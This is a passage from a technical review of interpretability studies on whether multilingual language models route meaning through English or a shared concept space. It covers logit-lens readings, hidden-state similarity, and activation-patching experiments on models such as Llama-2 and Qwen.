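The lens might return the English word "flower" because the other language has no token that matches as well. If that language's word for "flower" is split into several tokens and the first is only a letter or two, that token also begins many unrelated words, so its row in the unembedding matrix can't point specifically towards flowers.

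In the repetition task, the probability of the Chinese word rose no later than that of the English one, which fits this explanation. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is less pronounced when a language has its own tokens.

Their other results fit this explanation less well. The same single-token Chinese words took a clear detour through English in the translation and gap-filling tasks, so a missing token can't be the only cause. Estonian, which has almost no single-token words, behaved like Chinese on the repetition task. The Estonian result needs some caution, because it comes from adding up every token that could begin a word, including short fragments that fit many other words. The Chinese result doesn't depend on this method.

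It could still make the detour longer or stronger. One could test this by comparing single-token words with multi-token words in the same language. The German list has 45 single-token words and 59 multi-token words, but Wendler and colleagues don't report separate curves for them. The two groups would also have to be equally frequent, since the most common words are the most likely to have their own token.

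Words spelled the same in two languages, such as "fruit" in English and Dutch, cause a different error. Schut and colleagues mark such words separately in their results. Bayazit and colleagues kept words whose English and foreign forms begin with the same token, and that shared token can count towards both languages.

### English or the Latin alphabet

The lens might favour a script rather than a language. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) studied how models write the same words in different alphabets. In one example, they had Llama-2 13B write the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. In the upper half of the network (layers 20 to 40), the logit lens returned "ka", "adu" and "va", pieces of the word "kaduva" in Latin letters. The word is Malayalam, so neither an English word nor a language-neutral concept of a tiger explains the reading.

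To measure how often this happens, they had the models transliterate more than 130 words from Malayalam into five scripts and counted the steps at which a romanised piece of the word had a probability above 0.1. Such pieces appeared for all five scripts, and more often than earlier work had found in translation or copying. But they counted only in the last ten layers, which they chose because romanised pieces were visible there in examples, so the result is better evidence about how models prepare their output than about a concept space in the middle layers. Transliteration is also about sounds and letters, so it depends little on what a word means.

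The artifact argument applies to these readings too. If a hidden state encoded the syllable "ka" without any script, the lens might return the Latin letters because their tokens had the most training. Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that middle-layer readings can be poorly calibrated and don't treat them as causal evidence. Newer vocabularies make the readings even harder to interpret. Llama 3's vocabulary, for example, splits Devanagari characters into bytes, which are hard to recognise as Hindi.

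They therefore also intervened in the models. For 900 sentences in Hindi and Arabic, they subtracted the average hidden state for one script from the average for the other. Adding the difference at every layer could switch the script of the output while largely preserving its meaning. A vector averaged from the two languages also turned Greek, Thai and Cyrillic output into Latin letters. The reverse vector was less consistent, sometimes moving Polish towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic.

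The researchers then looked for the components that control the script. The attention step consists of parallel parts called heads, each of which adds its own output to the hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, five heads between layers 20 and 30 were enough to control whether the model wrote Hindi in Devanagari. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs at every step with outputs from a run on Devanagari text, all 70 romanised prompts produced Devanagari. Replacing only the top three heads or five random heads had no effect. The opposite replacement, towards Latin script, worked on 77% of prompts. Setting the ten most important heads to zero turned 20% of Devanagari outputs into Latin script but never turned Latin script into Devanagari. The researchers conclude that Latin script is the model's default.

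This is better evidence for a Latin default than the lens readings, because it relies on what the model writes. But it doesn't cleanly separate a switch to Latin script from a switch to English. The researchers counted a switch as successful if the output was in the right script, so a model that switched from Hindi to English would also pass. Most of the examples they print are romanised Hindi, Russian or Greek, so English can't explain all of the switches. Even then, the language sometimes changes. For example, a Marathi request for a short story produced one in romanised Hindi.

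Script alone doesn't explain why English words appeared first in Wendler and colleagues' translation task. French and German words also came after the English ones, even though both languages use the Latin alphabet. For Chinese, the lens returned "flower" before 花, rather than "hua", the Chinese word in Latin letters. A preference for Latin script could still add to a preference for English, especially in studies that classify the language of short fragments.

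### What the lens alone cannot explain

The unembedding matrix is the same at every layer and for every task. In the Chinese lists, copying and translation therefore use the same rows for "flower" and 花, but the two words rise in a different order. The hidden states must differ between the tasks in a way that affects which language the lens shows, so a fixed preference in the matrix can't be the full explanation. The hidden states could still contain a neutral concept combined with other signals, because in copying the Chinese word is already in the prompt, and attention can bring information about it directly to the last position.

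Grammatical words are harder for the artifact argument to explain. If the lens favoured frequent English words with their own tokens, "and" should be among the first to benefit, yet it never appeared in Schut and colleagues' Dutch example. Measurements also show that the logit lens underrates common tokens in early layers. The advantage in the third step would therefore have to come from how well an English row matches a particular concept, not from the word's frequency.

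Errors in content are also difficult to explain as the lens's choice of words. The clearest example is that Llama-2 preferred September to April when Zhong and colleagues asked it about the Japanese school year. By contrast, the Japanese readings from models trained heavily on Japanese fit both accounts, because that training also changed the output matrix.

The lens probably exaggerates a real bias towards English. The softmax alone can turn a slight bias into a near-total one, and the geometric method still finds some English, though less than the lens does. How much the lens exaggerates is unknown and probably varies between models.

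### Controls that separate the two accounts

| Control | Expected if the lens supplies the English | Expected if the model passes through English | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read hidden states without the output matrix | No English | English remains | Less English, but some in Llama-2 and Aya-23 (Bayazit and colleagues) |
| Use words that are single tokens in both languages | The detour shrinks or disappears | The detour remains | It remains in translation into Chinese (Wendler and colleagues) |
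| Give all token rows the same length and remove each token's average advantage | English loses much of its lead | English keeps its lead | Neither Wendler nor Bayazit and colleagues report this test |
| Retrain only the output matrix on balanced text | The language of the readings changes | English remains prominent | Not among the tests in these studies |
| Change hidden states and observe only the model's output | No sign of English in the effects | English content or a push towards English | A push towards English in three models (Qian and Scherrer) |

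Equalising the rows would be the easiest of the missing tests because it needs no new training. One could divide each row by its length, subtract each token's average score on unrelated prompts at the same layer, and see whether "flower" still scores highest. Even if it did, the English rows might simply point in better directions. Retraining only the matrix would help test this, because the middle layers would stay unchanged.

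*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that a GPT-2 trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, still developed shared representations in its middle layers. Shared representations therefore don't require English, which makes a language-neutral hidden state more plausible. But this doesn't show that a model trained mostly on English has one.

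Interventions provide the best evidence that the lens detects something real. Qian and Scherrer find the push towards English by patching, without using a lens, and their separate logit-lens check supports the same order of layers. However, a model can default to English output without first translating the content into English. Testing for that would require changing the concept and the language separately.

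## Comparing hidden states across languages, code and images

Researchers can also look for shared content by comparing hidden states directly, without turning them into words. They give the model the same content in two forms, such as an English sentence and its Chinese translation, and measure how similar the hidden states from the two runs are at the same layer. Then they check whether pairs that differ in content are less similar. This method doesn't use the unembedding matrix, so the advantage it gives English words can't affect the result.

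A sentence and its translation rarely have the same number of tokens. Researchers therefore compare the hidden states at the last token, which can draw on the whole text, or average over all the tokens. The usual measure is the cosine:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones.

### Why a high similarity can mean nothing

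For example, the hidden states (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99, entirely because of the 10 on the first axis. If every hidden state at that layer has the same 10 there, it carries no information about the text. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.

Real hidden states have a large shared component of this kind. *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that hidden states occupy a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Razzhigaev and colleagues in which this effect peaks in the middle layers of models that predict the next token. Raw similarity may therefore be highest in the layers where researchers hope to find a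 concept space, even for unrelated texts.

*LLM Neuroanatomy II* (Ng, 2026) shows the problem on a small scale. David Noel Ng publishes his experiments on his own website, without peer review, though he has released the code for his layer experiments. One of his readers, Evan Maunder, had given a model the same sentence in English, Mandarin and Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and the three hidden states were nearly identical through the middle layers. Ng then gave Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, two texts with different content, a sentence about photosynthesis and a line of verse about the moon and the tide, each in English and Chinese. By about layer 5, all six pairs of hidden states had a similarity close to 1, including photosynthesis in one language paired with the moon in the other. The near-perfect similarity in Maunder's experiment is therefore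 not, on its own, evidence of shared meaning.

The differences between the types of pair are more informative. Averaged over the layers, the similarity was 0.920 for translations, 0.882 for different content in the same language and 0.835 for pairs that differed in both. Compared with pairs that differed in both, sharing the content raised the similarity by 0.085, nearly twice the 0.047 increase from sharing the language.

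Ng subtracted the average of the four hidden states at each layer to remove the component they shared. In the first few layers, sentences in the same language were still more alike than translations, but from about layer 10 to layer 50, translations were clearly the most similar pairs. The similarity between translations fell sharply from about layer 55. In the middle range, sentences in the same language with different content had negative similarities. Ng interprets this as the model "actively separating" content from language.

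Subtracting the average would produce negative values anyway. The four vectors then add up to zero, and if they are equally long, their six pairwise cosines must add up to −2. If both translation pairs had a similarity of 0.8, the other four pairs would have to average −0.9. But the arithmetic doesn't determine which pairs are most similar, and translations also score highest in the raw averages. A bigger weakness is that the comparison uses only four sentences, and the two contents differ in style as well as topic. A model that represented only whether a text was scientific prose or verse would give much the same curves. Ng says in a follow-up that the result holds in four models with different architectures.

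A sound study therefore needs many texts and should subtract the similarity of mismatched pairs from that of matched pairs at each layer. Apart from whether their content matches, the two kinds of pairs should be alike, with similar lengths and styles. If the matched pairs share names, numerals or words, the mismatched pairs should too. Pairs in the same language with different content show how much of the hidden state depends on language.

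### The semantic hub

The broadest study of this kind is *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* by Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024). It is named after a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines information about a thing from separate regions for sight, hearing and other senses. The researchers propose that a language model likewise maps different kinds of input into one space, where inputs with the same meaning lie close together. They also propose that this space is easiest to read in the model's dominant language.

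The first test ran 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations through four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each: Llama-2 and Llama-3, trained mostly on English; Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese; and the multilingual BLOOM. In all four, the hidden states of a sentence and its translation were more alike than those of non-matching pairs, and the gap was widest in the middle layers.

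This counts against the view that each language has its own separate representation with a similar layout. If English and Chinese used different directions for the same concepts, a sentence would be no closer to its translation than to any other sentence until someone matched up the directions. Wu and colleagues compared the hidden states without matching them first, and translations were still closer. The two languages must share some directions, although the gap doesn't show how much of the hidden state this involves.

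The study also applied the logit lens. With Chinese Wikipedia text as input to Llama-3, the English translation of the next token was more probable than the token itself from layer 17 until layer 31. Baichuan-2's middle layers favoured Chinese when the input was English. In BLOOM, no language stood out, and the top tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. Yet BLOOM's hidden states for a text and its translation were similar too. So a model can share content between languages in a form that the lens can't decode into any of them.

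### Sums, code and formal notation

Wu and colleagues then compared arithmetic expressions written in digits with expressions written in words. "5+3" and "five plus three" had similar hidden states in Llama-3, which isn't surprising, because the vectors for "5" and "five" are alike before the first layer. A better test is to compare "5+3" with "two plus six", which has the same value but uses different numbers. Such pairs were more alike than pairs with different values. But expressions with the same value also tend to contain numbers of similar size, whereas a random pair may combine 5+3 with a product such as 12×8. Hidden states that encoded only the rough size of the numbers could therefore account for part of the difference.

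The lens readings for arithmetic are less clear than those for Chinese. When Llama-3 had to supply a missing number, the numeral and the English word for it were about equally probable until around layer 25, after which the numeral became more probable. In a strictly English phase, the word would have been more probable than the numeral.

The evidence on code comes from lens readings of Llama-2 rather than a similarity test. The researchers considered comparing the hidden states of functions with those of descriptions of what they do, but found the correspondence too abstract and inexact to show up as similarity. This deserves more than a footnote, because a function and its description are about as clear an example as programming offers of the same content in two forms. In the lens readings, after a comma in a Python list, the middle layers gave "and" a higher probability than "or", "not"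 or the token that actually came next. However, a comma often comes before "and" in ordinary English, so the reading may only show that the model hadn't yet taken the Python context into account.

A second result is harder to explain that way. The definition of Python's "range" function names its arguments "start" and "end", but a programmer calling the function writes numbers or variables in their place. Across 540 arguments, the model's hidden states in the early and middle layers were on average closer to the argument's name than to the expression it was about to write. The name describes what the argument is for and needn't appear in the program.

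The strictest similarity test compares sentences with their logical structures. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the structure lists Eleanor as the agent, Evelyn as the recipient and the cake as the theme, the thing sold. The sentence and the structure share most of their words, so some similarity is certain. Wu and colleagues therefore built a false structure for each of 2,233 sentences by swapping the two names, so that counting words could not distinguish it from the true one. In the Llama models and Baichuan-2, the sentence's hidden states were still more similar to those of the true structure, even after the researchers shuffled the order of the parts. BLOOM did little better than chance.

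To pass this test, the model must register who did what to whom, which the choice of words doesn't reveal. This is the best evidence in the study that similarity can reflect meaning, although the sentences are synthetic and the comparison is between English and half-English sentences. The researchers also looked for the words "agent", "recipient" and "theme" in lens readings taken just before a name. In Llama-3, "agent" nearly always ranked first, regardless of the name's role. The correct role ranked first only after the researchers subtracted each word's average probability. The effect was absent in Llama-2.

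### Images, sounds and steering across formats

Models that accept images cut each image into patches and turn each patch into a vector that takes the place of a token. Wu and colleagues compared 1,000 photographs with their captions in two such models, LLaVA and Chameleon, and 1,000 sound clips with labels such as "duck quacking" in SALMONN, an audio model. In all three, matching pairs had more similar hidden states than mismatched ones. Chameleon's result is stronger evidence than LLaVA's, because LLaVA receives its images through CLIP, an encoder already trained to match pictures with captions.

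The lens readings for images are weak by comparison. When LLaVA was given a plain red, green, blue or black image, the top token for a patch was the right colour word at most a little over 20% of the time. This is still far above chance, because a token picked at random from the whole vocabulary would almost never be right.

To test whether the models use the shared content, the researchers changed hidden states with vectors made from English words while the models processed other kinds of input. For text, they added the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" while Llama-3 continued Spanish and Chinese reviews and posts. This changed the sentiment of the continuations about as well as a vector made from Spanish or Chinese words did, with little loss of fluency.

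Wu and colleagues tried to get Llama-2 and Llama-3 to continue "4=1+" with 2 instead of 3. They took the vector from sums written out in English and added it at the plus sign. At the best strength, more than 90% of the sums came out as intended, with the model writing "2" and then "+1" to keep the sum correct. This shows that a direction from English sentences can change which numeral the model writes. Wu and colleagues also take the extra "+1" as a sign that the change affected the model's reasoning, but once "4=1+2" is in the text, a model would be expected to add 1 whatever happened inside it earlier.

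In the other three experiments, the researchers used rows of the unembedding matrix instead of hidden states. Adding the row for "start" and subtracting the row for "end" at the opening bracket of a "range" call changed up to 67% of 159 one-argument calls into two-argument calls. The researchers also gave Chameleon images with two colours and overwrote the patches of one colour with the vector for a third. At the best layer, the model named the new colour and still got the other one right in over 80% of cases. If the vector had simply made the model more likely to say the new colour, such as "blue", it should have interfered with both colours. With SALMONN, they used vectors to replace the animal in a recording with another, for example a mammal with a bird, and asked whether it was a mammal. The probability of "yes" moved in the expected direction as they made the vector stronger.

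The audio result is the most interesting because the added vector stood for an animal's name, while the answer is "yes" or "no", so later layers must have worked out something from the animal. This shows that they can use an English word's vector in place of a sound. In an ordinary run, however, the sound may still reach the answer by another route. The best strengths or layers also came from a search.

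### Do wrong answers go with poor alignment?

If a model answers questions in other languages through hidden states it shares with English, it should do worse on questions whose hidden states differ most from those of the English versions. Ravisankar and colleagues tested this question by question with the Discriminative Alignment Index (DALI), which measures whether a text can be matched with its translation using the model's hidden states. They applied it across 24 languages and three tasks: reading comprehension, choosing the end of a story and common-sense reasoning.

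In their example, a story begins "I am a cat" and ends with either "Meow!" or "Woof!". The model reads both versions in English and in French, which gives four hidden states at each layer. The question counts as aligned at a layer if both pairs of translations are more similar than either crossed pair, which matches one ending in English with the other in French. Because the test uses only the order of the similarities, a component common to all the hidden states distorts it less than it would distort a raw average of similarities.

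With two endings, the test is rather easy, since one question in six would pass if the four similarities were in random order. The researchers therefore added a stricter version, in which translations must also be more alike than the two endings in the same language. At layer 14, 92.9% of the Hindi stories passed the first test but only 64.9% passed the second. The second test is demanding because two versions of one story in Hindi share every word except those in the ending. A third measure leaves out the answers and checks whether a text is closer to its translation than to any other text in the set.

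The researchers then split the questions that a model answered correctly in English into those it also answered correctly in the other language and those it didn't. With Llama 3.1 8B, this gave 33 comparisons, one for each combination of task, language and measure. In 30 of them, alignment at the best layer was higher for the questions answered correctly in both languages, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight. The paper calls the association strong, which seems to overstate it. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 33, so there is probably a real effect, but the three measures use the same questions, so they aren't independent confirmations. A poor translation could also lower both the alignment and the accuracy, without either causing the other.

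Activation patching gives better evidence. The researchers turned the questions into multiple choice with lettered answers. For each question that Llama got right in English but wrong in the other language, they copied one hidden state from the English run into the same layer of the other run. For 148 Italian reading questions, copying at the second-to-last token of the prompt worked best around layer 14 of 32, where it corrected 68.9% of the answers.

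To test whether the English hidden state had only carried over the correct letter, the researchers copied from an unrelated English question with the same letter as its answer. This corrected 27.7%, and the remaining 41.2 percentage points depended on the content of the question. Copying at the last token in the final layers corrected almost everything, but only because the model then outputs the answer it had already reached in English.

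The model can therefore use a hidden state from an English run in the middle of an Italian one, and that state carries information about the specific question. The paper also concludes that misalignment in the middle layers is the main cause of the errors. The patch can't show this, because it copies over everything that went well in the English run, perhaps including a partly worked-out answer. A hidden state from a German or Spanish run with the right answer might work just as well. The researchers compared other languages only with English, so the experiment doesn't show that resembling English itself matters. They also patched only this one model.

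### Running the middle layers twice

Ng's best-known result came from repeating a block of seven middle layers in Qwen2-72B in 2024, not from comparing languages. He left all the weights unchanged, and the hidden state passes through the block twice before it continues. Ng reports that the modified model took first place on a public leaderboard that combined six benchmarks.

Ng later applied the procedure to Qwen3.5-27B, using one set of questions on mental arithmetic and another on how people feel in social situations. On 16 questions of each kind, repeating layers 24 to 34 raised the arithmetic score by 0.12 and the social score by 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1. With so few questions, some of the thousands of arrangements would score well by luck, so he retested 397 of the best on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 social ones. On these larger sets, repeating layer 33 alone raised the social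 score by 0.095 and the arithmetic score by 0.018 (about two questions). Repeating longer blocks added little more. He chose the final arrangements by their scores on the larger sets, so luck may have inflated those scores too.

Ng connects this to his similarity curves, since the blocks that help when repeated lie within the range where the hidden states of translations are most alike. He argues that a layer that works in a format-agnostic space can take its own output as input. This second part of the argument is reasonable, because if running a block twice doesn't break the model, the hidden states that leave the block must be close enough in format to those that enter it. Belrose and colleagues' finding that disabling almost any single layer of Pythia does little harm is consistent with this.

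But a format can be stable across layers without being shared across languages. If a model kept English and Chinese entirely separate, and each language's format stayed the same from layer 10 to layer 50, its middle layers could be repeated just as easily. Ng's questions don't test several languages either. Duplication therefore supports the idea that middle layers do something different from the first and last ones, and perhaps that more of it helps, but it doesn't show whether languages share a space. The success of layer 33 is also hard to reconcile with Ng's earlier view that middle layers form circuits that have to run as a whole.

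### Similar hidden states, different predictions

Similarity studies assume that hidden states close to each other represent the same meaning. Scott and colleagues questioned this in August 2026 using words with two senses, such as "bank" and "mouse". They compared the hidden states for the same word in two contexts in GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, using between 242 and 260 sentence pairs per model. In Qwen, the median distance (1 minus the cosine) was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle layers (15 to 48 of 64) and 0.42 in the late layers. Distance also peaked in the middle layers of the other two models, though the peak was smaller in Llama. The logit lens predictions from the two hidden states, however, grew further apart with depth and differed most at the end.

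The toy vectors show how this is possible. Suppose the output row for "river" is (0, 5, 0) and the row for "money" is (0, 0, 5), ignoring normalisation. The hidden state (10, 1, 0) then gives "river" a logit of 5 and "money" a logit of 0, and (10, 0, 1) reverses these logits. Each state makes one word about 148 times as probable as the other, even though the cosine similarity between the states is 0.99. The similarity is high because both states have a 10 in the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the prediction because both output rows have a 0 there.

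When the researchers copied the late hidden state from one context into the other, about 95% of the ten most probable next tokens matched those of the source context. This confirms that the differences between the late hidden states affect the model's predictions, although copying a hidden state near the last layer is almost the same as copying the prediction itself.

"Convergent" is a strong word for what the researchers found. In Llama, the late distance was still 0.48, compared with 0.19 for an unambiguous word that had only changed position in the sentence. The researchers also kept only pairs with clearly different predictions, and this selection partly accounts for the large difference at the end.

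The choice of sentences is a more serious reason to doubt that the distances measure word senses. One pair is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". These models read from left to right, so at "pen" both runs have seen the same text, and the hidden states must be identical. In other pairs, such as "The bank of the river was muddy" and a sentence about going to the bank to deposit money, the clue also comes after the word, so any difference at "bank" comes from the earlier words, which don't determine the sense. The general warning about cosines still holds because it follows from the geometry.

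Scott and colleagues suggest that methods such as semantic search might work better with hidden states from the middle layers. They cite Skean and colleagues, who found in 2025 that intermediate layers often provide better features for such tasks than the last layer. The finding is consistent with a middle stage that holds meaning in an accessible form, but also with a model whose last layers specialise in predicting the next token and whose middle layers keep a separate representation for each language.

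If two forms of the same content still have similar hidden states after the controls, that is good evidence that those states share some component. Low similarity is weaker evidence that they don't, because a large language-specific component can mask a small shared one, and cosine similarity weights each direction by its size rather than by how later layers use it.

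## Changing the middle layers: patching and circuit studies

Two hidden states can be similar without later layers using what they share. To test whether a model uses some content, researchers change a hidden state while the model is running and see how the answer changes. Circuit studies also trace which learned features produce the answer. Both kinds of study have found content that models use in more than one language. Their results seem to differ on when a model selects the language of its answer, though this is partly because the studies use different tasks.

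### How activation patching works

Activation patching needs two prompts, a source and a target.

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the hidden state at one position after layer $j$.
2. Run the model on the target prompt. When it reaches layer $j$, overwrite the hidden state at the chosen position with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and compare the output with what the model gives without the patch.

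For a patch at the last position of both prompts, the second step is

$$h_{n_T}^{(j)}(T) \leftarrow h_{n_S}^{(j)}(S)$$

where $S$ and $T$ are the source and target prompts, and $n_S$ and $n_T$ are their last positions.

The rest of the target prompt stays in place, and later layers can still read from it through attention. Suppose the source prompt asks for the Italian word for "book" and the target prompt asks for the Chinese word for "lemon". If the copied hidden state already contains the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept of a book, the later layers will take the concept of a lemon from the target prompt, and the model will answer "limone". If the copied state contains both, the answer will be "libro". Repeating this at every layer shows the layer at which each piece of information appears in the hidden state.

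More precisely, patching only the last position shows when the information arrives there. The model may have computed it earlier at another position in the prompt. Qian and Scherrer, who also patch only this position, warn that a patch without effect doesn't mean the signal is absent from the model.

### Book and lemon

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran this experiment on Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers. Each prompt gave five example translations and then a sixth word to translate. The source prompts went from German to Italian and the target prompts from French to Chinese, and the words to translate in each pair always stood for different concepts. There were 200 pairs, with 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts.

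For each pair, the researchers tracked four possible answers, one for each combination of concept and language. They scored these as Wendler and colleagues had, but also counted synonyms from the multilingual dictionary BabelNet. They dropped pairs in which two of the answers could begin with the same token.

| Layer patched | Most probable answer | What the patch changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Nothing |
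| 12–16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) | The language |
| 17–31 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) | The language and the concept |

So at the end of the prompt, the output language appears in earlier layers than the concept. The second boundary isn't sharp, since the concept seems to appear gradually, from about layer 16 to layer 20.

The hidden state at layers 0–11 may still carry information even though patching it changes nothing. In a follow-up, the researchers used source prompts with the usual layout but random words in random languages, so there was no correct answer. Patching from these prompts at layers 0–11 did no harm either. When the source prompt had the final quotation mark but no examples before it, performance began to drop at layer 4. When they changed the quotation marks and shuffled the characters of the source prompt, the probability of the right answer became very low. They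 conclude that the hidden state in these layers mainly marks the place where a translation should go.

The fourth answer, 书 ("book" in Chinese), didn't become likely at any layer. Of the four answers, it would be the best evidence that concept and language are separable, because it combines the concept from one prompt with the language of the other. But its absence isn't evidence against separability. By the time the concept of a book reaches the last position, the instruction to write Italian is already there, so the patch copies both.

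### Averaging a concept over several languages

Dumas and colleagues considered two explanations for these results. The first is that the model represents concept and language independently. The hidden state would be the sum of a concept part and a language part in separate directions, so either could change without the other. The second is that the two are entangled. The model would have separate German and French versions of the concept "book", and would need a separate mechanism for every ordered pair of languages. Ten languages would require 90 mechanisms, while the first explanation requires only ten, one to express concepts in each language.

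They first produced the missing answer by patching the last token of the word to be translated, instead of the last position of the prompt, at layer $j$ and every layer after it. Later positions that attended to this word then received the activations of the German "Buch" in place of those of the French word for lemon. When the patch began at any layer from 0 to 15, the model answered 书 ("book") with high probability. When it began at layer 16 or later, the model answered 柠檬 ("lemon"), because attention had already carried the concept of lemon to the end of the prompt.

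Both explanations fit this result, since an entangled model could have used its mechanism for translating German into Chinese. To tell them apart, the researchers took hidden states for the same concept from five prompts, which asked for translations from German to Italian, Dutch to Finnish, Chinese to Spanish, Spanish to Russian and Russian to Korean. They then patched in the average of these states. If concept and language are independent, the concept keeps its full strength and only the language part becomes a blend, as in Schut and colleagues' mixtures for the capital of Canada. If they are entangled, the average mixes five different representations, which the researchers expected to interfere with one another.

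The average worked better than the hidden state from a single German prompt. It also improved translation in Llama-2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya-23-8B. The layers at which a patch changes only the language were harder to identify in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, which suggests that these models determine language and concept closer to the same time.

A translation may need only one token, so Dumas and colleagues also tested whether the model could write a definition from an average. The target prompt listed words with their definitions, such as "apple" followed by "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin". They inserted the average for another concept at the last token of the final word and let the model continue. They then used an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, to score how close the result was to definitions in BabelNet.

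The definitions were at least as good as those the model wrote when it received the word normally, and averaging across languages worked slightly better than using a single language. It made little difference whether the hidden states came from translation or definition prompts, which means that the hidden state for a word isn't tied to one task. The score is a rough measure, though, and depends mostly on whether the definition is on the right topic.

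### Could averaging help for another reason?

Dumas and colleagues tested the simplest alternative explanation, that averaging removes noise from the example words in each prompt, by averaging over five sets of examples while keeping the language pair the same. This brought no improvement, so the gain depends on having several languages. They suggest that the model may fail to connect a word with its concept in some languages, and that the other languages then outweigh the error in the average.

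Another problem is the choice of languages. One of the five words in the average was Chinese, which was also the language of the answer, so the average included a hidden state for 书 itself, which the model could have copied. The paper repeats the test for other languages, and this objection doesn't apply when the answer's language isn't among those averaged. It also doesn't apply to the English definitions, because none of their source prompts contained English words to translate or asked for English.

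Voting may also work without a shared concept. Take a toy model in which German "Buch" is (1, 0) and Dutch "boek" is (0, 1). These vectors have nothing in common, and their cosine is 0. Suppose the model has learned to translate both into Chinese, so that the row for 书 is (5, 5). Either word alone gives 书 a logit of 5:

$$5\cdot 1 + 5\cdot 0 = 5, \qquad 5\cdot 0 + 5\cdot 1 = 5$$

Their average, (0.5, 0.5), also gives a logit of 5. If the model first rescales every vector to length 1, the average becomes about (0.71, 0.71) and the logit rises to about 7.1. Averaging has improved the translation even though each language has a separate direction for the concept.

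Mixing would do harm only if it also raised the scores of wrong words, and a hidden state with 4,096 numbers has a lot of room to keep concepts apart. So the experiment counts against an entangled model that can't use mixtures, but not against one in which five language-specific states each add some evidence for the same word. I think this second kind of model is unlikely, mainly because Wu and colleagues found that translations have similar hidden states even before anyone matches up the directions of the two languages. That wouldn't happen in the toy model.

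A stricter test would use a hidden state that the model has never produced. One could estimate its concept part from some languages and its language part from other words, add the two, and check whether the sum works as well as a real hidden state. The mixtures and steering vectors of Schut and colleagues come close to this test.

The choice of concepts also limits the result. They come from a list of 200 picturable words in Basic English, such as "book" and "lemon". These nouns have a close equivalent in nearly every language, so they are the most likely to show a shared concept. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge this and say they would like to test concepts such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. A model might have a language-neutral concept of a lemon and still represent politeness, legal terms or grammatical words separately for each language.

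### Relation, language and answer in factual recall

A factual question such as "The capital of France is" has a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an answer (Paris). Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, patched the last position of such questions in three multilingual models. XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion) are decoder-only models like Llama, with a single stack of layers that processes the prompt and generates the answer. mT5 has one stack that processes the text and a second that generates the answer.

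The source prompt was always in English. The researchers used three kinds of prompt pairs, each of which separates a different piece of information.

- *Same language, different subject and relation.* They copied from "The capital of France is" into "The language spoken in Germany is". If the answer is "Berlin", the relation has arrived but the French answer hasn't. If it is "Paris", the patch has brought the whole answer.
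- *Different language and subject, same relation.* They copied from "France's capital is" into a Spanish question about Germany's capital. An answer with the German capital in English would mean that the copied state specifies the language but not yet the city.
- *Different language and relation, same subject.* They copied from "France's capital is" into a Spanish question about the official language of France. If the answer is "París", with the Spanish accent, the relation has arrived without the language.

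In XGLM and EuroLLM, patching the middle layers often produced the last outcome. Patching later layers also changed the language of the answer, and patching still later layers carried over the answer itself. The order was therefore relation, language, answer. In mT5, the relation and the language carried over at about the same layers (15 to 21 and 15 to 19, respectively), so the experiment couldn't separate them.

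Both groups describe this as the opposite of the order that Dumas and colleagues found, but in either order the answer comes last. In a translation prompt, the model only has to work out the output language before it retrieves the word. In a factual question, it also has to work out the relation, and it does so before the language. Fierro and colleagues suggest that in both cases the model first builds an instruction at the last position, such as "name the capital, in English", and later layers apply it to the subject. They found that an instruction built from an English question also works on a subject in another language, which is good evidence that the representation of subjects is largely language-neutral.

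The answer may not be language-neutral. If a model recalled the concept of Paris and then put it into words, copying activations from the English question about France should, at some layers, make the model answer the Spanish question about Germany with "París". This seldom happened. The fact seems to reach the last position already in the language of the answer.

*Lost in Multilinguality* reports that in Llama-2, by contrast, a correct answer often appears in English first and the last layers then fail to convert it to the target language. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) proposes a similar sequence, with English-centred recall followed by conversion to the target language in the late layers, and tests it on 2,862 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The findings may differ because the models do. XGLM and EuroLLM were trained on a more balanced mix of languages than Llama-2,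 and a model that has seen many facts in Spanish may rely less on English to recall them.

The way the models produced the answer also varied by language. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the feed-forward steps supplied it in most languages, but in English it came mainly from attention. So a model can share its representation of a subject across languages and still retrieve facts about it in different ways.

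These results cover only questions that the models answered correctly. XGLM got just six facts right in Japanese and seven in Persian, and the researchers dropped languages with so few correct answers. Models may process languages they handle badly in quite a different way.

### Whole sentences and a default to English

Qian and Scherrer moved from single words to whole sentences and added better controls. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction but badly in another, for example well from Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the hidden state at the end of the prompt from the good run (the donor) into the bad one. They tested 22 such pairs of directions, plus nine pairs of languages on multiple-choice reading questions.

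A better translation after a patch could have several causes, so they compared four kinds of donor:

- the hidden state for the same sentence;
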